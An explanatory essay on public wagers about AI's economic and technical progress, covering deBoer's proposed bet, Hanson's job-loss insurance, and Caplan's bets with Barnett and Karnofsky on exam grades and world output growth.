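In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer proposed a broader bet. He offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the economy would remain basically normal until 14 February 2029, and he would win only if all seventeen of his conditions held. The conditions included that unemployment not exceed 18%, that output not grow by more than 35% in total, and that employment in professional and business services not fall by more than 35%.

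The most criticized condition was that deBoer would lose the bet if any "occupational category" in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures lost half its jobs. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, thought this might have been rash, because a tiny category could shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 while the rest of the economy did not change.

How likely this is depends on what counts as a category. The bureau has 23 major groups of occupations, but more than 800 detailed ones. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

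1 − 0.999²³ = 2% for the major groups

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ = 55% for the detailed occupations

So deBoer could be almost certain to meet the condition or more likely than not to fail it, depending on what one word means. A commenter on deBoer's post suggested a minimum size of a million jobs, which would remove most of the difficulty. In *zeshen's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

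Bettors on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, saw the same weakness. In *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, they gave a 61% chance that all seventeen conditions would hold. However generous most of the conditions are, the bet can't be safer than its weakest one. In a separate Manifold market on the individual conditions, bettors gave the one about occupations a 71% chance and the limit on productivity growth 78%.

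Critics also complained that the other limits were too generous. DeBoer replied under Kling's post that unemployment had reached 15% a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set limits another such disaster wouldn't break. Hanson had faced the same difficulty with labor's share of income. An ordinary recession can break a limit set near normal values, but a large effect of AI will not break one set far from them.

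Comparing two groups of workers would help with this. Recessions hurt many kinds of job at once, so a bet could be about how much faster employment falls in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the others. The bettors would need to agree in advance on which occupations belong in each group. They might still argue about whether interest rates or education explain the difference, as economists do about young workers, but a pandemic would be less likely to decide the bet by itself.

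Kling also criticised the bet's three-year term. He gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but expected many or all of the limits to be breached within six to eight. In that case deBoer would win the bet but still have been wrong to be a sceptic. Alexander declined the three-year version for a similar reason. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he expected AGI in the early 2030s and thought the economic effects might take a few more years, so he offered the same bet for 2036. Alexander and deBoer disagree about AI, but their forecasts for early 2029 may be nearly the same.

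### Insurance against losing most jobs

After ChatGPT's release, Hanson proposed a kind of insurance that works much like a bet. He thought it plausible that machines might someday take most jobs quite suddenly. Most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so they would then depend on charity. He wanted them to buy protection while investors still thought the danger remote and would sell it cheaply. It would work like this:

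1. Someone defines the event precisely. Hanson suggested that labor force participation might have to fall from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a stated date.
2. A fund buys a broad mix of shares, bonds and property from around the world.
3. The fund splits each of its units into two claims. One claim delivers the unit if the event happens by the date, and the other delivers it if the event does not happen.
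4. Workers buy the claims that pay if the event happens. Investors buy the others.
5. If the event happens, workers receive the assets and can sell them to pay for food and rent. If the date passes without it, investors receive the assets.
6. As the date approaches, workers move into claims with a later date.

Exactly one claim of each pair will pay, so the two together are worth the same as a whole unit:

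price of the unit = price if the event happens + price if it does not

Suppose a unit costs $100 and the worker's claim costs $4, so the investor's claim must cost $96. A worker with $4,000 can buy claims on 1,000 units, worth $100,000 at today's prices, but loses the $4,000 if the machines don't come. The investor gets a slightly better return than from owning the fund, as payment for bearing the risk.

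The price ratio, 4/100, would also serve as a public forecast of a 4% chance that machines take most jobs by the claim's date. Prices for claims with different dates would show how that probability rises over time. Such a market would be much more informative than Hanson's 2014 bets, since anyone could trade and prices would move with the news.

The ratio can differ from the probability, however. If machines made the fund ten times as valuable, investors who cared only about expected wealth would pay more for claims on it in that case, because those claims would be worth more. With a true probability of 5%, the ratio would then be (0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) = 34%. But a dollar matters less to someone who has become ten times richer. For an investor who holds only the fund and values every doubling of wealth equally, the two effects cancel and the ratio is 5% again. Workers would probably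 push it somewhat higher, because they want the claims most in the case where they lose their wages.

### What $300 a year would buy

Hanson gave the example of a worker who earns $30,000 a year and faces a 1% chance each year of losing the job to machines. Insurance would cost about 1% of the wage, or $300 a year. But an actuarially fair policy at that price would pay only $30,000, one year's wages, for the permanent loss of the job.

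To replace the wage permanently, the worker needs enough capital to live on the returns. If the worker spends $30,000 at the start of every year and the rest earns a return *r*, the capital needed is

$30,000 × (1 + *r*) / *r*

| Yearly return after the event, above inflation | Capital needed | Fair premium at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $780,000 | $7,800 |
| 20% | $180,000 | $1,800 |
| 100% | $60,000 | $600 |

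At ordinary returns, the premium would take about a quarter of the worker's pay, which hardly anyone earning $30,000 could afford. The premium would be cheap only if asset values rose enormously after the event. Hanson has reason to expect this because in his growth model the economy doubles at least yearly once machines can replace workers. Prices might also fall, letting people live on less. But the $300 figure is too low even on the most favorable line of the table. The insurance would be least adequate if machines took the jobs without making the economy grow quickly.

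### Would it pay, and who would buy it?

One serious flaw in Hanson's suggested event is that labor force participation counts people who are looking for work as well as people who have it. If machines took most jobs and half of all adults kept applying for the rest, participation would stay at 50% or more and the insurance would pay nothing. The share of adults who actually have jobs would be a better measure.

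The other flaw is the 10% threshold. Participation in the United States is a little over 60%, so a fall to 12% would remove about four in five people from the labor force without triggering a payment. A decline from 35% to 10% that took eleven years would not trigger one either. Hanson offered the definition only as a possibility, and payments in stages, say at 40%, 30% and 20%, would avoid the worst of these problems. Workers who lost their jobs early could also sell their claims before the event if investors thought it likely.

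Switching to later dates is also risky. If machines improve quickly just before a worker's claims expire, the next set might cost 20% of the fund's price instead of 1%, and the worker would be unable to renew after paying for years. Buying claims with distant dates from the start would help, but they cost more.

The plan handles nonpayment much better than an ordinary bet. The fund already holds everything it may have to deliver, so payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent or on finding a bettor like Hallquist. The money also keeps earning a return in the meantime. But workers would still depend on courts and governments to honor the claims when most adults have lost their incomes, and investors about to lose everything would have good reason to dispute whether the event had happened.

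One reader asked why anyone should expect payment if the owners of the machines had taken over the government. Hanson replied that capitalists tend to prefer enforcing property rights, and that relying on voters' generosity seemed riskier. His reply is plausible if many people hold the claims and the law recognizes them long beforehand. That preference would not help if an AI took power from the capitalists too, as some of the people most worried about AI expect.

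Hanson thought regulations might forbid selling such claims to workers, and that changing those regulations could be most of the work. He suggested that technology firms might buy claims for their employees to show that they took the danger seriously, and that cities or regions might later buy them for residents. The people who most need the insurance have the least to spend, so someone else would probably have to buy it for them. Covering 160 million American workers for $60,000 each would require claims on about $10 trillion of assets. Covering them for $780,000 each would require about $125 trillion, well over half of what American households own.

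Sceptics should be happy to sell the insurance, because an investor who put the chance of the event at one in a thousand would regard the $96 claim as an almost certain $100, plus whatever the fund earned. The cheaper the insurance is, the less it matters to the buyer whether Hanson is right about the date. Even so, Hanson knew many people who were worried about AI and had failed to persuade any of them to set it up.

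## Caplan's bets on exams and world output

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan has found it easier to get people to bet against him. By 2024 he had made more than twenty public bets without losing one, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about his bets. He expected to lose eventually because he planned to keep betting. Two of his bets concern AI. He bet that no AI would reliably get As on his exams by January 2029, and that world output would neither quadruple nor halve by the end of 2044.

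### From a D to an A

The exam bet began when Alex Tabarrok told Caplan that existing AIs could beat most of their economics students. In January 2023 Caplan tested this by giving ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm, which has six true-or-false statements to explain and two short essays. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, which was even worse than he had expected. He concluded that Tabarrok was wrong and suspected that enthusiasts were showing people only the best output.

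In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett quotes an exchange that followed between Caplan and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson compared ChatGPT to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan agreed that ChatGPT's D was impressive in some sense, but said he could not get excited about it for now.

Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, thought the scores would soon improve and challenged Caplan to a bet. They agreed on these terms:

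- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It gets one attempt at each.
- Caplan grades the answers as if a student had written them.
- Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan wins $500.
- Barnett paid his stake in January 2023, on terms meant to compensate him for expected inflation.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with the next older one. The bet is off if this happens to more than four exams.

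Besides his 95% base rate of disappointment for new technologies, Caplan cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing is as important as you think it is while you are thinking about it. He also thought enthusiasm for AI looked more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction.

Requiring five As out of six favored Caplan more than it may seem. He later wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B within three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam is a coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of at least five As is

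(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 = 11%

So he could expect a good deal of progress and still be almost 90% sure of winning. (The true figure was probably a little lower, because a model that does well on one of his exams is likely to do well on the others.)

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and a reader, Collin Gray, gave it the same exam. "To my surprise and no small dismay, GPT-4 got an A," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Its score of 73 out of 100 would have been the fourth highest in the class.

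| Exam | Model | Grader | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor economics | ChatGPT | Caplan | 31/100 | D |
| Labor economics | GPT-4 | Caplan | 73/100 | A |
| Labor economics | GPT-4, separate attempt | Barnett | 66/100 | A |
| Economic problems and public policies | GPT-4 | Caplan | 74/90 | A |

GPT-4 got full marks for explaining what two economists on the reading list had argued. It got only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing car mechanics must raise their wages, which Caplan considered basic supply and demand. Barnett gave GPT-4 the exam separately and graded the essays much more harshly than Caplan had. In the two attempts, the model gave opposite answers to a question about credit markets, scoring 4 in one and 10 in the other. The bet allows only one attempt at each exam, so such variation could lose Barnett an A or two, though it did not do so here.

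### Checking for leaked answers

Caplan's first explanation was that GPT-4 had seen his January blog post, which contained the exam with suggested answers. Several knowledgeable friends assured him that the model had no new training data, but he had only their word for this.

An unpublished exam was a better check. Caplan had just written a midterm for a new course, so there were no earlier exams GPT-4 could have learned from. Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. The exam is headed "Fall 2023", presumably by mistake, since Caplan published the result on 3 April 2023.

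One question was about a Caplan essay on unpaid internships, which may well have been in the model's training data. The model scored 12 out of 15, losing points because it missed his comparison with the benefits of school. It got full marks on the first question, a calculation about pandemic policy that it could not have looked up. These scores are evidence against the idea that it was reciting answers.

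Several readers complained about the grading. GPT-4 lost five of fifteen points on a question about universal basic income, partly because it didn't say that the real purpose of an experiment would be to convince believers that the policy is misguided. One reader said the model lost points for disagreeing with Caplan's politics. If so, it deserved a higher score.

### What Caplan conceded

After the first A, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." In January he had written that he doubted AI would be an exception, but he now called GPT-4 the exception that proves the rule. He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If the six exams are independent, that corresponds to the AI having about a 90% chance of an A on each one. In January he had been expecting something like 50% by 2029.

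That July he wrote that Barnett seemed likely to beat him. By early 2025, bettors on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to a listing beside the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. There seems to be no public record of a settlement or concession since then, or of anyone running the full six-exam test, so the bet is formally open until January 2029. Barnett can now use models that have solved open problems in mathematics and physics, and it is hard to see how Caplan could win without unusually severe grading.

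A reader of the original bet had warned that AI developers might not bother with exams, since passing them has no economic value except to students who cheat. The reader would have preferred to bet on marketing copy or film scripts. But the developers didn't need to target Caplan's exams, because a model trained on a very broad range of text could already answer them.

### The bet Barnett had already lost

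In April 2022, nine months before Barnett bet on fast AI progress against Caplan, he and Besiroglu offered to bet against it. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones in response to a LessWrong post that had put the chance of AI reaching extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years above 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu would bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of the milestones by the start of 2026. Alternatively, they would risk $1 for every $3 of their opponent's that it would reach no more than one by the start of 2030.

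| Milestone | Barnett's later view of it |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing per run was doubling every six months, which would be fast enough |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
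| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, at the first attempt | Programs could pass the tests without being correct |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than an expert had suggested |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at about human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
| A self-driving Tesla making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive farther than that in a lifetime |

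Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 bet, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 bet. Barnett thought he would probably lose the second bet but took it because, at those odds, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

A critic pointed out that someone could believe the original 30% claim and sensibly refuse both bets, which required 50% or 75% confidence in the milestones. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give two of the milestones a much higher chance. That seems right for test scores but is less clear for washing dishes, since an AI could be dangerous on a computer network without being able to handle physical objects.

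Within months, a model beat earlier ones on MATH by a surprisingly large margin. Barnett then downloaded the problems for the first time. He found that many were simple, and that the previous record of 6.9% had come from GPT-2, an old and small model. By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose the 2026 bet. He conceded on 16 March 2023, Besiroglu followed that December, and both paid. About three years after the offer, AI had passed the benchmarks and reached the mathematics milestones, but had not yet met the dishwashing robot or Tesla milestones.

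Barnett explained on Manifold that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. In particular, he had not noticed that, on past trends, he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. This is an odd mistake for someone who studied AI trends, and it is a more useful lesson than the loss itself. Caplan had also compared AI with other technologies instead of asking how fast AI was improving. Barnett observed that AI had taken ten years to go from barely understanding English to earning a D.

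Barnett had changed his mind, but he still did not expect AI to transform the economy immediately. In 2023 he said that, over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047, although he said his basic model had not changed. The two dates were still more than twenty years apart because he thought regulation, war and other delays could keep impressive software from changing the world quickly.

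### Feast or famine

Caplan has a bet on world output with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, while Caplan, like Hanson, expects the full effect to take decades. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. They adjust the payment for inflation.

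Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so his break-even probability is

1,000 / (1,000 + 5,000) = 16.7%

and Caplan has to be at least 83.3% sure. To reach four times its 2024 level in twenty years, world output must grow each year by

4^(1/20) − 1 = 7.2%

At 3% a year, roughly its usual pace, world output would be only 1.03²⁰ = 1.8 times as large after twenty years. The 4.5% that Moll and Imas consider plausible for rich countries would make it 2.4 times as large if the whole world achieved that rate. Caplan can therefore win comfortably even if AI raises growth by half. A few East Asian countries have sustained growth above 7% for decades, but the world never has, and Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

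The longer the acceleration takes to begin, the steeper it has to be:

| World output grows 3% a year until | Growth then needed each year to 2044 |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.2% |
| 2029 | 8.6% |
| 2034 | 11.5% |
| 2039 | 20.8% |

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives some idea of how much automation this would take. In its model, world output grows by 12% a year when machines do 40% of tasks, even with several sources of delay included. That would be just enough if machines reached that share by 2034 and growth stayed that high for ten years. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model may well be missing important parts of the economy. By late 2026, even American productivity showed little sign of such a change.

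### Why boom and collapse are on the same side

The bet puts a fourfold boom and a halving of output on the same side because Karnofsky is undecided about whether AI's effects will be dramatically good or dramatically bad, while Caplan doubts that they will be dramatic at all. With a bet on a boom alone, Karnofsky would have lost if AI caused a disaster, even though he would have been right that AI mattered enormously.

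The 16.7% therefore applies to the two outcomes together. Someone who gives a boom a 10% chance and a collapse an 8% chance should take Karnofsky's side, but refuse the same odds on either outcome alone. So the bet reveals very little about how hopeful Karnofsky is.

The bet also counts disasters unrelated to AI. One reader put Karnofsky's chances of winning at about 10% and attributed much of that to the risk of war. If a nuclear war halved world output, Karnofsky would win the bet but might have trouble collecting the money, and his win would not support his view of AI.

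### The judge in his own case

Caplan decides who has won, judging output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky agreed to let Caplan decide because official statistics could miss the most important part of what happens. For example, if autonomous AIs were building large amounts of machinery in space that no human bought, sold or used, national accounts might leave it out, but under the terms Caplan would try to count it.

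Falling prices create a less exotic problem. Suppose software makes up 1% of the economy, and AI then multiplies the amount produced by 100 while its price falls by 99%. Nothing else changes. Measured at the old prices, the economy has almost doubled:

0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99

Output has grown by about 1% when measured at the new prices. Statisticians usually use something in between, but no single measure is correct, and the outcome of a bet about very large changes could depend on the choice of measure.

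Having a judge with money at stake is an obvious weakness, and Caplan recognized this when he wrote that he was humbled by Karnofsky's trust. He also has a record of reading terms literally. He won a bet with the commentator Mark Steyn about countries leaving the European Union because Britain withdrew on 31 January 2020, a month after the deadline. Caplan wrote in *Steyn on Our EU Bet* that Steyn accepted this with good grace. A reader joked that it would be funny if AI now raised output by only 3.99 times.

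The wording should protect Karnofsky in such a case. He wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output reached the threshold, and if the measured figure were 3.99, it would surely be plausible that the true figure was 4. If Caplan can't judge, Tabarrok is the first of three substitutes. Caplan also probably values his reputation as a bettor more than $5,000.

### A second bet with Barnett

Caplan had already made a narrower bet on output with Barnett in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 got an A on his exam. Under Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any single year before 2043. Caplan staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500, so Barnett breaks even if his chance of winning is 20%. They set the amounts in shares of an American stock index bought that July, because Caplan saw that $2,000 would be trivial if Barnett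 was right.

Caplan could lose either bet and still win the other. If world output grew 8% every year, it would be 4.7 times as large after twenty years, so Karnofsky would win, but Barnett would lose because growth would not reach 30% in any year. If output grew 30% in one year and 3% in each of the other nineteen, Barnett would win, but Karnofsky would lose because output would reach only 2.3 times its starting level.

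Barnett's reasoning was close to Hanson's 2008 growth model, in which machine workers multiply much faster than human ones. Caplan answered that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, the worst of them political. He asked how output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to collect the right building permits, and cited nuclear power as an industry stifled by regulation. The bet requires only 30% growth, a rate at which output takes a little over two and a half years to double. Caplan made Barnett's forecast sound more extreme than it was, but his argument still applies because 30% growth would also be unprecedented.

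Forecasters disagree about this bet. In 2025 the community on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Caplan an 85% chance, while bettors on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* gave that growth a 45% chance, which leaves him 55%. Only a few dozen people took part in each. People can differ this much even when they agree about what AI will be able to do. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, two debaters estimated the chance of explosive growth if AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. One said 65%, and the other said 10% to 20%.

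### What the A should change

Tabarrok is the clearest example of someone who was right about exams but still doubts that a boom will follow. He told Caplan that AI could already beat most of their students, which was about three months premature. In August 2026, when MacAskill and his partners bet on explosive American growth, Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he would side with the sceptics. These views are consistent, because a model can write an excellent answer about occupational licensing without removing any licensing requirements.

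Losing the exam bet would therefore not show that Caplan is wrong about output. It does not affect his argument about bottlenecks, because a power station needs permits however capable the software is. His other argument, a general suspicion of exciting technologies, is weaker, because it had just misled him badly about language models. In July 2023 he relied on it again, accusing Barnett of a focusing illusion and quoting Kahneman's maxim as he had when he made the exam bet, and he gave no sign that he trusted it less.

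How much less he should have trusted it depends on how surprising the A was. Suppose Caplan began with a 95% chance that AI was an ordinary overpromised technology and 5% that it was a real exception. Suppose also that an A so soon had a 5% chance in the ordinary case and a 50% chance in the exceptional one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that AI is an exception becomes

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 34%

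If an exceptional AI has a 25% chance of making output quadruple or halve by 2044, and an ordinary one has a 1% chance, the probability that Karnofsky wins rises from about 2% to about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they imply that Caplan should have considered himself about four times as likely to lose as before, and could still have accepted Karnofsky's odds.

In April 2026 Caplan still scoffed at the idea that AI would drive humanity extinct. He had just made the same prepaid bet with Greg Colburn, for $250, as he had with Yudkowsky. But in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026), he also granted that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

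On the same assumptions, one more surprise as large as GPT-4's A would raise Karnofsky's chance of winning to about 21%, and Caplan should then refuse the bet at 5–1. The mathematical proofs of 2026 might be such a surprise, since AI researchers had not expected them nearly so soon, but another good exam result would no longer surprise anyone.
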